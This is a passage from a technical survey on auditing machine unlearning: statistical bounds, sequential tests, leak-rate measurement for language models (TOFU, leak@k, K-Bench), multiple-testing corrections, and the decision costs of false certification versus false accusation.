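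Sarmasarkar and colleagues used large batches because certified methods add noise that hides the effect of a small batch, so guesses about small batches would rarely beat chance. In a version of model clipping with too little noise for a certificate, a batch-by-batch audit gave a bound of 0.112 with batches of 750 and 0.007 with batches of 100, even after the first step of unlearning. For the six batches, they used a stronger method that scores all 20 splits. It needs 50 calibration runs for each split, so one audit takes about 1,100 training runs, compared with 60 for the audits of uncertified methods. At 45 minutes per run, the audit would take more than a month on a single graphics processor.

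We can still infer from the zero bound that model clipping probably leaks less than gradient ascent. To get a positive bound, the auditor needed to average about 3.3 correct guesses out of six, against three by chance. It fell short of that over 100 runs, while gradient ascent gave a positive bound with batches of 500.

The method would also plausibly forget well, because it comes close to starting again from almost blank weights. In the test with ε = 100,000, it held the length of the weight vector close to 0.225, while the original could be as long as 30. It then ran about 4,000 noisy steps on the retain set and trained normally for the rest of the 50 epochs.

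Another certified method in the study, rewind-to-delete, also had small bounds. It goes back to an earlier saved model, retrains from there without the forget set and adds noise. Its guarantee requires computing every gradient on the full dataset, and the resulting model was only about 4% accurate, so it had learned little that it could forget.

### How much of the gap comes from the auditor

Sarmasarkar and colleagues also audited two methods on simple convex problems, where a proven ε should be closer to the true value. The first, output perturbation, limits the length of the weight vector and adds Gaussian noise. The second is the noisy Newton step of Sekhari and colleagues.

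| Proven ε | Bound for output perturbation | Bound for the Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 10.2 (ceiling) | 2.33 |

For output perturbation, nearly all of the gap between the claimed ε of 5 and the audit's estimate comes from the auditor, because the published noise levels are consistent with δ = 0.01 and an almost exact guarantee. The auditor assigned each model to the more likely source, which makes both error rates about 19% and the estimated ε ln((1 − 0.01 − 0.19)/0.19) ≈ 1.4.

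With the same noise and 100,000 models in each group, a stricter cut-off would have given a much better bound, about 4.3. The auditor would have flagged only the most extreme models, about 2.5% of one group and 0.01% of the other.

The proof for the Newton step is also loose. Sarmasarkar and colleagues searched for data that would maximize the step's leftover error, but the error reached only 22% of the proven limit. That gap is enough to explain why the step's bound at ε = 5 is 0.29 instead of 1.45. For logistic regression, the error reached only 0.003% of the limit, and the audit gave a bound of zero.

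These experiments show that a small bound can come from a weak audit, a loose proof or both. They don't show which explanation applies to model clipping, where the audit can't report a value above its ceiling of 3.2. For the convex audits, Sarmasarkar and colleagues trained 50 models of each kind, fitted bell curves to the weights and drew 200,000 test points from those curves. A neural network audit would lack the advantage of getting test points without a separate training run for each. The 95% confidence covers the random draws, but not errors in the fitted curves.

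### Stopping early

An auditor can save training runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough, but doing this with an ordinary test raises the false rejection rate. An auditor who tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first rejection, rejects a true null about 14% of the time.

González, Dulce Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Auditing Differential Privacy*, avoid this with a test that works like a series of bets. The auditor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets against the privacy claim. At each step it gets one output X from an algorithm run on one dataset and one output Y from a run on a dataset that differs by a single record. The new balance is

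new balance = old balance × (1 + λ · [f(X) − f(Y) − τ])

Here f is a score that the auditor learns from earlier outputs to tell the two groups apart, and λ is the size of the bet. The threshold τ is the largest average difference in scores that the claim allows:

τ = √2 · (1 − 2(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε))

If the claim is true, the auditor cannot expect to make money on any bet. The balance then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The auditor can therefore check after every step and reject the claim when the balance reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of rejecting a true claim.

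Testing this way can take far fewer observations. González and colleagues tested four faulty ways of releasing an average, each with a claimed ε of 0.01. Their test rejected three of them every time, after 192 to 331 observations on average, and rejected the fourth in 85% of trials after about 1,140. An earlier test with a fixed sample size had failed to detect two of the four with 500,000 observations.

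The test rejected a claim of ε = 0.01 for a faulty version of DP-SGD, a standard way to train models with differential privacy. The rejection came after about 60 observations, before training had finished. After 2,500 observations, the lower bound on ε was 0.59.

An unlearning audit would probably save less. In González and colleagues' audit of differential privacy, each DP-SGD observation came from a single training step because the auditor could see the gradients. An unlearning certificate usually covers the final model, so each observation would take a full run of training and unlearning.

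The test is also weak against large values of ε, as González and colleagues note for values above about 0.6. With their limits on bet size, rejecting a claim of ε = 3 takes at least 148 pairs of outputs, even if the two groups never overlap, while the fixed test with Clopper–Pearson confidence limits needs 76. When the provider is honest, the balance rarely reaches 20, so the audit usually continues until the budget runs out and early stopping saves no runs.

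### Conflicting verdicts on fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the retain set is one of the simplest unlearning methods, and auditors disagree about whether it works. It failed the audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues, and failed the relative test of Ribero and colleagues every time. But *Auditing Machine Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten unlearning methods on six datasets and found that fine-tuning can unlearn effectively.

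| Audit | What it tests | Result for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | Whether guesses about which data the model unlearned beat chance | ε above 80 on images and 16 on text |
| Ribero and colleagues | Whether unlearned models are closer to retrained models than to the originals | Fails |
| Ye and colleagues | Whether the model passes a "proof of ignorance" | Can succeed |

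Theory gives some reason to expect simple fine-tuning to fail at unlearning. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2024) study this problem using linear regression in *Understanding Fine-tuning in Approximate Unlearning*. If the original model already fits the retain set well, its error and gradients there are small. More training on the retain set then changes the weights very little, so most of the forget set's influence can remain.

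How much of the deleted data's influence remains after fine-tuning depends on the settings, since a higher learning rate or longer training moves the weights further. Sarmasarkar and colleagues fine-tuned for 50 epochs after 400 epochs of training, while Ribero and colleagues used a simplified version without tuning it. "Fine-tuning" therefore covers a range of methods, and some may remove much more of that influence than others.

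The audits also differ in what they can detect. Sarmasarkar and colleagues combine thousands of guesses over repeated runs, so they can find a trace that is faint in each image. The relative test can miss such a trace because its margin is wide. Ye and colleagues designed their audit to avoid retrained models and large numbers of shadow models, which makes it more practical but removes the comparisons that reveal faint traces. A model could pass their audit and still give the 66% success rate that Sarmasarkar and colleagues' result implies.

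Ye and colleagues also report that fine-tuning can succeed "even when the target data remain in the original dataset". If this means the model kept training on the data, their audit must measure something other than the data's influence, because a retrained reference would never have trained on that data.

The evidence that fine-tuning left a trace in the CIFAR-100 models is stronger than the evidence that it can remove all of the data's influence. Random selection rules out most other explanations for the auditor's success, whereas passing the test is weak evidence of full removal unless the test could have detected a trace of that size. The trace does not show that anyone could recover the images, so a provider that claims only that its model no longer reveals the data could still be right.

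The audits agree more closely on Hessian-based methods. Ye and colleagues found that these methods fail even with a formal certificate, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues got their largest bound from one of them. Running both audits on the same fine-tuned models would show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from the tests rather than the settings.

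## Testing whether a language model still holds forgotten knowledge

A provider may claim only that its language model no longer gives out certain information, such as someone's home address. This claim is about what the model can produce, regardless of where the information came from, so the auditor has to test a different hypothesis.

### Writing the claim as a hypothesis

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually draws one at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Let r(x) be the chance that an answer to prompt x reveals the information, and r₀ the rate at which the auditor would refuse a certificate. The hypotheses are

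null: r(x) ≥ r₀ for at least one prompt x in the agreed set

alternative: r(x) < r₀ for every prompt x in the agreed set

The null is "not forgotten", so α limits false certification.

The provider's claim covers every prompt, but the agreed set has to leave some out, because any model can repeat an address that the prompt already contains. A prompt can also carry information less obviously. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that puts 100 optimised tokens in front of each question. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that prefix can hold about 1,500 bits. With the attack, the model answered about 55% of nearly 1,300 four-option questions correctly, and storing that many answers takes about 1,430 bits. This shows only that the prefix had room for the answers. But a prefix optimised on a model overfitted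 to the test questions raised a different model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%, so a prompt can carry knowledge from one model to another.

The rate r₀ cannot be zero either, because a model can guess correctly. One benchmark tests whether a model can give the new number of a Polish bus route that the operator had renamed from 666. A model retrained without the news article about the change still produced the correct number, 669, at least once in 64 attempts.

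A retrained reference would show how often guessing succeeds, but large language models usually lack one, so evaluations rely on proxies, as the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes. For data that entered during fine-tuning, Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, suggest using the public model from before the fine-tuning as a substitute, because it was not trained on the private data. It was not trained on the retain set either, so they estimate the retain set's effect on questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, and correct for it. This substitute is not available for data from the original training run.

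### How many clean samples the auditor needs

Suppose the auditor sends one prompt n times and sees no leak. If the true leak rate were r₀, the chance of this would be (1 − r₀)ⁿ. To reject the null at level α, the auditor needs

n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − r₀)

At the 5% significance level, an auditor needs 299 samples with no leaks to conclude that the leak rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to conclude that it is below 0.1%. If the auditor decides beforehand to tolerate one leak, the 1% limit requires 473 samples.

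A leak rate of 1% may sound low, but it gives a 63% chance of at least one leak in 100 tries. More generally, after n clean samples the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the chance of a leak in the next k tries is below

1 − 0.05^(k/n)

The test also fails many good models. A model with a true leak rate of 0.1% has only a 74% chance of producing 299 samples without a leak, and a model with a rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance. If the information is easy to guess, r₀ has to be well above the guessing rate, or even a model that never had the information will fail.

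Independence is easier to ensure here than with planted marks. A fixed model's repeated answers to the same prompt are independent if the software makes a fresh random draw each time. A provider that stored and reused answers would break this assumption.

### Bounding leaks over sampled answers

Most evaluations use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so gives one answer per prompt. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead sampled answers and put an upper confidence limit on the leak rate. For a yes-or-no leak, they used the Clopper–Pearson limit, which gives the sample sizes above when none of the sampled answers leaks.

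They also cover scores between 0 and 1, such as the share of the secret that an answer contains. If F(x) is the share of n samples that score x or less, then with confidence 1 − α

chance of a score above x ≤ 1 − F(x) + √(ln(1/α)/(2n))

This holds for every x at once, so the auditor may choose the threshold after seeing the scores. However, a 1% limit then takes about 15,000 samples even if none exceeds the threshold, compared with 299 when the auditor fixes the threshold in advance.

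In one test, Scholten and colleagues used a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Under greedy decoding, the model appeared to have forgotten. With sampled answers, the upper limit on leakage exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. That alone does not prove a leak, because too few samples would also produce a high limit, but the sampled answers did include correct ones.

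Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, measure how leakage grows with repeated attempts. For a yes-or-no score, leak@k is the chance that at least one of k answers leaks. If c of n sampled answers leak, their estimate for one question is

1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

which is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain a leak. They drew 200 answers to each forget-set question in TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and used another model to judge whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives averages over the questions.

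| Model | Leak in 1 answer | Leak in 128 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 88.6% |
| Gradient difference | 26.1% | 83.5% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 4.1% |
| Retrained without the forget set | 16.9% | 62.2% |

Gradient difference trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. NPO (negative preference optimisation) penalises the original answers more gently, and BLUR-NPO is a variant of NPO. Reisizadeh and colleagues propose RULE, which samples answers during unlearning and adds those that leak forgotten knowledge to the forget set.

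The last row weakens Reisizadeh and colleagues' conclusion that almost all existing methods fail to forget. The retrained model never saw these authors, so its "leaks" must be lucky guesses or generous scoring, yet they reach 62.2% by 128 answers. NPO closes about 69% of the gap to the retrained model at one answer and 53% at 128, so its forgetting is incomplete but substantial. RULE leaks much less than the retrained model. That suits a promise not to disclose the answers, but a model that had never seen the data would guess them more often.

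Leak@k is also an estimate and has no confidence limit. If none of 200 answers to a question leaks, the estimate is zero for every k, but the data are still consistent with an 85% chance of at least one leak in 128 new attempts. The average over many questions is more reliable than the estimate for any one person's secret.

Results also depend on the sampling settings. Many services sample only from the most probable tokens, including just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a limit called top-p. On TOFU, leakage rose steeply with more attempts when top-p was 1.0 but hardly rose when it was 0.2. An auditor therefore has to test the settings that users will get, and a certificate is no longer valid if the provider changes them.

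### Which prompts the bound covers

These limits apply only to the prompts sampled. An auditor could send 299 queries about an address in English, see no leak, and still learn nothing about how the model would answer the same question in French. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) extended TOFU to five languages in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* and found that forgetting in one language carried over to others very unevenly, and best between languages that share a script and family.

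Testing each of TOFU's 400 questions about 20 forgotten authors 299 times would take 119,600 answers. Drawing 299 prompts at random from a large pool and sampling one answer to each needs far fewer answers, but it bounds only the average leak rate over the pool. If one prompt in 1,000 always reveals the secret, the audit has a 74% chance of missing it, and anyone who knows that prompt can get the secret on the first attempt.

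Random sampling also does not simulate an attacker who searches for a prompt that extracts the forgotten knowledge. The auditor can run such a search but must first measure its power, as with membership attacks. One way is to hide known secrets in a test model and count how many the search recovers.

### When the verdict depends on the scoring

The auditor also has to decide what counts as a leak, and scores based on word overlap can get this backwards. Miao and colleagues give an example where the reference is a full sentence naming J.K. Rowling as the author of the Harry Potter series. A short answer that correctly names her scores lower than a sentence that copies the reference but names "Jhon" instead, so the model that knows the answer appears to have forgotten more.

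TOFU's forget quality has a similar weakness. It depends on the probability the model gives to a paraphrase of the correct answer. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Llama 3.1 forget 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors, then scored it twice. They report forget quality as the logarithm of the p-value, so values nearer zero look better.

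| Model and reference answer | Forget quality |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning, paraphrased answers | −20.73 |
| After unlearning, paraphrased answers | −5.03 |
| After unlearning, original answers | −31.05 |

The model seems to have forgotten a great deal when tested on the paraphrases. It looks worse on the original wording than the untouched model did on paraphrases, and it still reproduces the original answers word for word in the examples that Cho and colleagues print.

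The exact size of the drop is doubtful. The figures are described as base-10 logarithms, but with 40 questions per model, the usual number for 1% of TOFU, the smallest possible p-value is about 2 × 10⁻²³, so the logarithm could not fall below −22.7. The figures may be natural logarithms or come from more data. Either way, the verbatim answers show that the paraphrase score did not detect the failure.

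Cho and colleagues propose a measure that needs no reference answer. It samples 100 answers per question from the unlearned model and 100 from a retrained one, then computes the probability each model assigns to the other's answers. By this measure, many methods with good forget quality left the model further from the retrained one than it was before unlearning. This is strong evidence against the claim that these methods match retraining, but weaker evidence that the model still holds the forgotten knowledge, because a model that produces gibberish is also far from a retrained one.

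Multiple-choice tests can mislead in both directions. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Pal, 2025) found that they often overstate success because they ignore what a model writes freely. *K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, September 2026), a larger experiment, found the reverse for some methods. Yu, Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on invented personal details and then applied the unlearning method NPO. The model's score for recalling the details in free text fell from 0.78 to 0.52, but it still picked the right option 95% of the time. A model retrained without the details picked it 11% of the time, so the 25% expected from guessing would have been the wrong benchmark for forgetting.

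### K-Bench: testing a model that uses tools

K-Bench tests agents that can search documents and look up records before they answer. Its data describe 5,000 invented people, each with a date of birth, address, occupation and employer, and the agent is supposed to forget 1,000 of them. Yu, Jiang and colleagues put the details in one place at a time: the model's weights, its prompt, a collection of texts or a database. They then check six outputs, including the agent's reasoning, the results its tools return, its final answer and a summary it writes on request. A query counts as a leak if a detail the agent should have forgotten appears in any of them.

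They chose their statistical tests before running the evaluation. For each main comparison on Llama, they asked 200 questions in each of three runs, with and without the unlearning method, giving 600 pairs of outcomes. McNemar's test uses only the pairs where the outcome changed. If the method has no effect, a change from leak to no leak is as likely as the opposite. For example, if 20 pairs changed and 15 of them were improvements, the two-sided p-value would be 4.1%. They calculated that 600 pairs give the test more than 95% power to detect a 30% relative drop in leakage.

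The null hypothesis here is that the method has no effect, so rejecting it does not show that the model has forgotten. With StaR, a filter that removes secrets from the agent's reasoning, the share of queries that leaked secrets from the weights fell from 68.2% to 31.2%. The drop is highly significant, but almost a third of queries still leaked. K-Bench's top verdict therefore requires both a significant drop and leakage of 2% or less.

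How much an auditor finds depends on which outputs it reads. The table shows leaks from Llama 3.1 before any unlearning.

| Where the secret is | Final answer only | All six outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 15.2% | 68.2% |
| Prompt | 19.2% | 22.3% |
| Collection of texts | 20.3% | 60.2% |
| Database | 83.2% | 85.5% |

When the secret was in the database, StaR cut leaks in the final answer from 83.2% to 46.3%, but the total leak rate stayed at about 86% because the lookup tool still returned the secret. Across three base models, 14 of 57 verdicts on unlearning methods changed when the auditor read all six outputs instead of only the final answer. Whether it is fair to count all six depends on what users can see, because a tool result that stays on the provider's servers is less of a disclosure than one shown on screen.

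Standard benchmarks that test only the weights did not detect the secret when it was in the prompt, the texts or the database, even though the Llama agent leaked it on 22% to 86% of queries. This is more a gap in the audit than a failure of unlearning, since the provider could delete the record from the database.

Yu, Jiang and colleagues also tested twenty published methods on secrets in the weights, with one run of 200 forget-set queries per model, and concluded that none demonstrably removed the secret. On Llama, they classed 16 of the 20 as having broken the agent, a label for any model that fails to complete at least half of its tasks properly. But the unmodified agent already failed on about half, and the retrained reference on 63%, so even a model that had forgotten the secret perfectly would have been classed as broken. The other two base models give better evidence, because their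 retrained references failed on only 0% and 6% of tasks. Those references scored 0.87 and 0.93 on K-Bench's overall scale, while the best of the twenty methods reached 0.73 and 0.74.

These results come from greedy decoding and a fixed set of questions, so a persistent attacker could extract more. Rewording the questions made little difference on Mistral, the only model where the comparison was clean.

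### Choosing the metric after seeing the results

With so many possible scores, prompts and settings, a provider can often find one that its model passes. Suppose a model has not forgotten, and ten independent tests would each pass it 5% of the time. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

If a test has a 5% false certification rate, a provider that runs it ten times independently and reports only the best result raises that rate to 40%. Trying twenty useless unlearning methods and submitting one that passes raises it to 64%. Real scores tend to be correlated, which makes the increase smaller but seldom removes it.

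If the provider needs to pass only one of ten tests, the auditor can divide α by ten (the Bonferroni correction). For a zero-leak test with a 1% limit, this raises the number of samples from 299 to 528. The extra samples take little effort, but the correction works only if the auditor knows how many tests the provider tried.

K-Bench uses the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict. It ranks m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies

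p-value ≤ (rank/m) · α

and rejects that null and all those ranked before it. This limits the expected share of false findings among all the findings, under conditions on how the tests depend on one another. That suits a survey of many methods, where a few mistakes among dozens of results do little harm. An auditor who issues certificates may want the stricter correction, because each false certificate affects the people whose data is still in that model.

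Pre-registration deals with choices that no statistical correction can count. Before the first query, the auditor records the prompts, the decoding settings, the rule for what counts as a leak, the number of samples and the pass mark. The auditor should also record what happens after a failure, because repeated attempts make a pass more likely. A model that leaks 1% of the time passes a 299-sample test once in 20 attempts, so a provider allowed ten fresh attempts would pass at least once 40% of the time. Pre-registration does not fix a poor metric. An auditor who pre-registered TOFU's paraphrase score would still have missed the answers that Cho and colleagues' model reproduced.

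### Removed or only not shown

In K-Bench, the method that performed best on two of the three base models leaves the secret in the weights. It recognises questions about people the model is meant to forget and scrambles their names before the model processes them. Yu, Jiang and colleagues gave it a perfect list of whom to block, which a real system would not have. Such a system could pass a zero-leak test, because the test can establish that the model did not reveal the secret, but not that the secret was removed.

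To test whether unlearning has removed knowledge, researchers train the unlearned model a little further and see whether the knowledge returns. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, trained models on some of the forgotten facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a model that seemed to have forgotten its target information but returned almost to its original level after brief retraining.

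Such a recovery counts as evidence only if the extra training did not supply the answers. Feng and colleagues checked this with Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed and so could not have been trained on its invented authors. Training it on questions about some of these authors improved its answers about others. The benchmark's questions evidently share patterns that make the answers easier to guess. The auditor therefore needs to give the same extra training to a control model that never had the information. If the unlearned model recovers much more than the control, the information was probably still in its weights.

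Xiang and colleagues found signs of hidden knowledge without training the models further. They adjusted each model's internal signals in a single direction as it ran and recovered 50% of the forgotten knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model.

TOFU and K-Bench may overstate how well unlearning works, because both add their invented facts by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that facts learned this way are easier to remove permanently than facts from a model's original training.

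If further training recovers the knowledge, that refutes the claim that it was removed, but not the claim that the unlearned model doesn't reveal it when prompted. A well-supported upper limit on the leak rate may be enough protection if customers can only send prompts and the provider controls the settings and filters. If the provider publishes the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, anyone can attempt the recovery, and a certificate based only on prompts no longer covers all the ways people can use the model.

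## The costs of false certification and false accusation

An auditor who knows a test's two error rates still has to choose a verdict. The better choice depends on the cost of each error and on how likely it was, before the test, that the provider had kept the data.

### Who pays for each mistake

A false certification harms the people in the forget set most. The model may still reveal their data, and the provider can cite the certificate in response to any later complaint. The regulator loses credibility if a leak exposes the mistake. Honest competitors are also at a disadvantage, because they accepted a less accurate model to get the same certificate.

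A falsely accused provider pays fines, loses customers and may have to retrain its model needlessly. The fines go to the state, but the computing used for retraining is wasted. *The AI right to unlearn*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the computing cost of retraining after every deletion request as "astronomical".

An auditor who answers to only one of these groups will tend to neglect the other's costs. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proves a simple version of this for AI systems in general. If a regulator counts only failures and the fallback fails less often than the system, withdrawing the system always looks better than keeping it, however expensive the fallback is. Similarly, a regulator judged only on leaks would do best by refusing every certificate.

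### The rule that minimises expected loss

Let w be the probability, after the test, that the provider has not deleted the data. Suppose that a false accusation costs 1 unit, a false certification costs r units, and a correct verdict costs nothing. Then

expected cost of certifying = r · w

expected cost of refusing = 1 − w

Certifying is cheaper when

w < 1/(1 + r)

*Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) derives the same threshold for medical screening. If missing a disease costs twice as much as a false alarm, a doctor should act once the probability of disease reaches one third. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the rule in terms of odds: accept a claim only if the odds in its favour exceed the cost ratio. If a false certification costs ten times as much as a false accusation, the auditor should certify only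 when w is below 1/11, or 9.1%.

To find w, the auditor needs a prior probability π that the provider kept the data. With "forgotten" as the null, a provider that kept the data passes with probability β and one that deleted it passes with probability 1 − α. After a pass,

w = πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)(1 − α)]

The table works this out for a prior of 20%, a cost ratio of 10 and α = 0.05.

| | Power 0.6 | Power 0.9 |
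|---|---|---|
| Deleted the data and passes | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 | 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76 |
| Kept the data and passes | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Chance of non-deletion after a pass | 9.5% | 2.6% |
| Expected cost of certifying | 0.95 | 0.26 |
| Expected cost of refusing | 0.905 | 0.974 |

At a power of 0.6, the auditor should refuse the certificate whether the model passes or fails, so the test cannot change the decision. Certifying every model that passes would cost 0.84 per provider on average, slightly more than the 0.80 for refusing everyone without testing. At a power of 0.9, certifying every model that passes lowers the average cost to 0.24.

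The power at which a pass starts to justify a certificate is

1 − (1 − π)(1 − α)/(πr)

| Prior chance of non-deletion | Equal costs | False certification 10 times as costly | 100 times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Any | Any | 82% |
| 20% | Any | 62% | 96% |
| 50% | Any | 91% | 99% |

"Any" means any test whose power exceeds its 5% significance level. With a 5% prior and a cost ratio of 10, the auditor could certify without testing, because the prior is already below the 9.1% threshold.

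A decision about a fine needs different error costs. Suppose that wrongly fining a provider is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one go. The regulator should then impose a fine only if the chance of non-deletion is above 10/11, or about 91%. With a 20% prior, failing the test at power 0.9 raises that chance to 82%, which rules out a certificate but doesn't justify a fine. To justify one at the same power, α would have to be 2.25% or less.

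### Why 5% is an arbitrary level

Fixing α at 0.05 ignores the prior, the costs and the amount of data. The alternative is to choose the cut-off that minimises the average cost:

(1 − π) · α + r · π · β

A weak unlearning method might leave a planted mark working 30% of the time, compared with 10% after a real deletion. The table uses the same 20% prior and cost ratio of 10.

| Queries | How the auditor sets the cut-off | Accuse at | α | β | Average cost |
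|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | α at most 0.1% | 10 hits | 0.05% | 59% | 1.18 |
| 30 | α at most 5% | 7 hits | 2.6% | 16% | 0.34 |
| 30 | Lowest average cost | 5 hits | 17.5% | 3.0% | 0.20 |
| 100 | α at most 5% | 16 hits | 4.0% | 0.04% | 0.033 |
| 100 | Lowest average cost | 18 hits | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.012 |

With 30 queries, the best cut-off has a false accusation rate of 17.5%. With 100 queries, the best rate falls to 1.0% because the auditor has enough data to keep both kinds of error low. A fixed 5% level is therefore too low for 30 queries and too high for 100. The 0.1% level that Sommer and colleagues chose for Athena would lead to a higher error cost here than refusing to certify anyone, although it suits the much stronger marks they tested.

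Error costs have the same effect in the approval of factory processes, where *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (2026) reports that a higher penalty for false acceptance steadily reduces false acceptances and increases false rejections.

### Where the prior comes from

Nobody has measured how often providers fail to unlearn data that they claim to have removed. The nearest official evidence concerns deletion in general. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that 32 European authorities collected questionnaires from 764 organisations and rated their overall compliance as "average". Some organisations used ineffective anonymisation instead of deleting the data, and many had difficulty with back-ups.

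These findings make a prior near zero hard to defend, but they don't provide a percentage, because the organisations described their own procedures and each authority chose which organisations to ask. Compliance could also be worse for models than for databases, given the incentives to skip unlearning.

An auditor can partly avoid the problem by working out which priors would change the verdict. With α = 0.05, a power of 0.9 and a cost ratio of 10, a pass justifies a certificate for any prior below 49%, so an auditor who puts the prior at 5% and one who puts it at 30% would reach the same decision. At a power of 0.6, the limit falls to 19%, and the two would reach different decisions.

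The prior probability of cheating also depends on the audit, because providers have less reason to cheat if they expect to be caught. A game between the provider and the auditor can model this dependence, which a fixed prior cannot capture.

### A game between the provider and the auditor

Lin and colleagues model the audit as a game in which the provider chooses ε and the auditor chooses m, the number of inspections. An ε of zero means complete removal, and an infinite ε means ignoring the deletion request. Each inspection costs the auditor c. If the model fails any inspection, the provider pays a fine p and must unlearn to a required level ε₀.

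Because unlearning costs accuracy, Lin and colleagues write the value of the model to the provider as

u(ε) = −G · η²/ε

where η is the share of the training data to be deleted and G is a constant that depends on the model. The chance of catching the provider is

D = 1 − e^(−mε)

The two payoffs are then

provider: u(ε) − [p + u(ε) − u(ε₀)] · D

auditor: γ₁ · (p · D − m · c) − γ₂ · ε

The weights γ₁ and γ₂ set how much the auditor cares about net revenue from fines and about thorough unlearning.

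If the auditor keeps m secret, it cannot influence the provider's choice of ε, so the auditor chooses m only to maximise p · D − m · c. One more inspection is worthwhile as long as the extra fines it brings in exceed its cost. Setting p · ε · e^(−mε) equal to c gives

m = (1/ε) · ln(pε/c)

or no inspections at all if ε is at most c/p. With a fine 20 times the cost of an inspection, the auditor makes no inspections at ε = 0.05, about 7.4 at ε = 0.14, three at ε = 1 and 1.4 at ε = 3. Very thorough unlearning is not worth inspecting for, and very poor unlearning is so easy to detect that a few inspections are enough.

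This produces the main finding of Lin and colleagues. When deletion requests cover more of the data, unlearning reduces accuracy more, so the provider chooses a higher ε. If fines are high, the auditor first inspects more, then less as requests continue to grow. In simulations with a simple model of handwritten digits, the number of inspections began to fall once requests covered about 4% of the data. Lin and colleagues note that China, with steep fines and many expected requests, has reduced how often it requires audits, while some EU countries have increased theirs. This comparison is weak evidence for the model because the jurisdictions differ in so many ways.

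They also find that the auditor does better by announcing m in advance. An auditor who cares mostly about revenue then makes fewer inspections, and the provider unlearns less thoroughly. In the simulations, announcing m raised the auditor's payoff by up to 563% and the provider's by up to 41%. The percentages mean little, because the auditor's payoff subtracts ε from money and can be close to zero.

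### The assumed detection rate is too high

The formula for D comes from the first of the two error inequalities for certified unlearning:

α + e^ε · β ≥ 1 − δ

Lin and colleagues solve it for β and assume that the auditor's test reaches the resulting minimum. At ε = 1 and a false accusation rate of 5%, this gives a missed-detection rate of 0.35. But the definition also requires

e^ε · α + β ≥ 1 − δ

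which puts the missed-detection rate at 0.86 or more. The best possible test therefore catches about 14% of unlearned models, not 65%. A test that missed only 35% would have to falsely accuse at least 24% of honest providers.

The problem is worse in their main analysis, which leaves out false accusations. If α is zero, the second inequality implies that β is at least 1 − δ. Lin and colleagues mention 10⁻⁹ as a typical δ, and at that value the auditor would catch at most one violation in a billion.

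This changes how large a fine has to be. Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives the condition for a party to obey the rules when false alarms are possible:

penalty × power > gain × β + cost of a false alarm × α

If we ignore the last term, a test with 65% power would deter a provider if the penalty were more than about half of what the provider gains by escaping detection. With 14% power, the penalty would have to be more than six times the gain.

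### Why more inspections do not solve this

In the game, detection improves quickly with repetition. Five inspections at ε = 1, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would catch 99.5% of violations. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that errors in repeated tests of one model may be correlated, but the formula would be wrong even if the errors were independent.

Failing a provider on any of five independent tests raises the false accusation rate to

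1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%

All five tests also examine the same model, so both error inequalities apply to the five combined. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) proves that these inequalities hold for any decision rule based on one output. With a false accusation rate of 22.6%, the five tests together can catch at most 61% of violations. If the auditor makes each test stricter to keep the overall false accusation rate at 5%, the limit returns to 14%, however many tests there are.

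If the auditor can have the provider repeat training and unlearning five times, producing a fresh model each time, the formula that Kairouz and colleagues derive for repeated outputs allows a power of up to 67% at the 5% significance level. That is a real improvement, but it requires five full runs instead of five sets of queries.

The game also gives the auditor an incentive to fine providers wrongly. In Lin and colleagues' version with false alarms, five inspections lead to fines for 22.6% of providers that have removed everything. The auditor's payoff counts those fines as revenue and subtracts nothing for the harm they cause. Even without false alarms, a provider at the required level of ε₀ = 0.1 would have a 39% chance of being fined after five inspections.

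### Which conclusions survive

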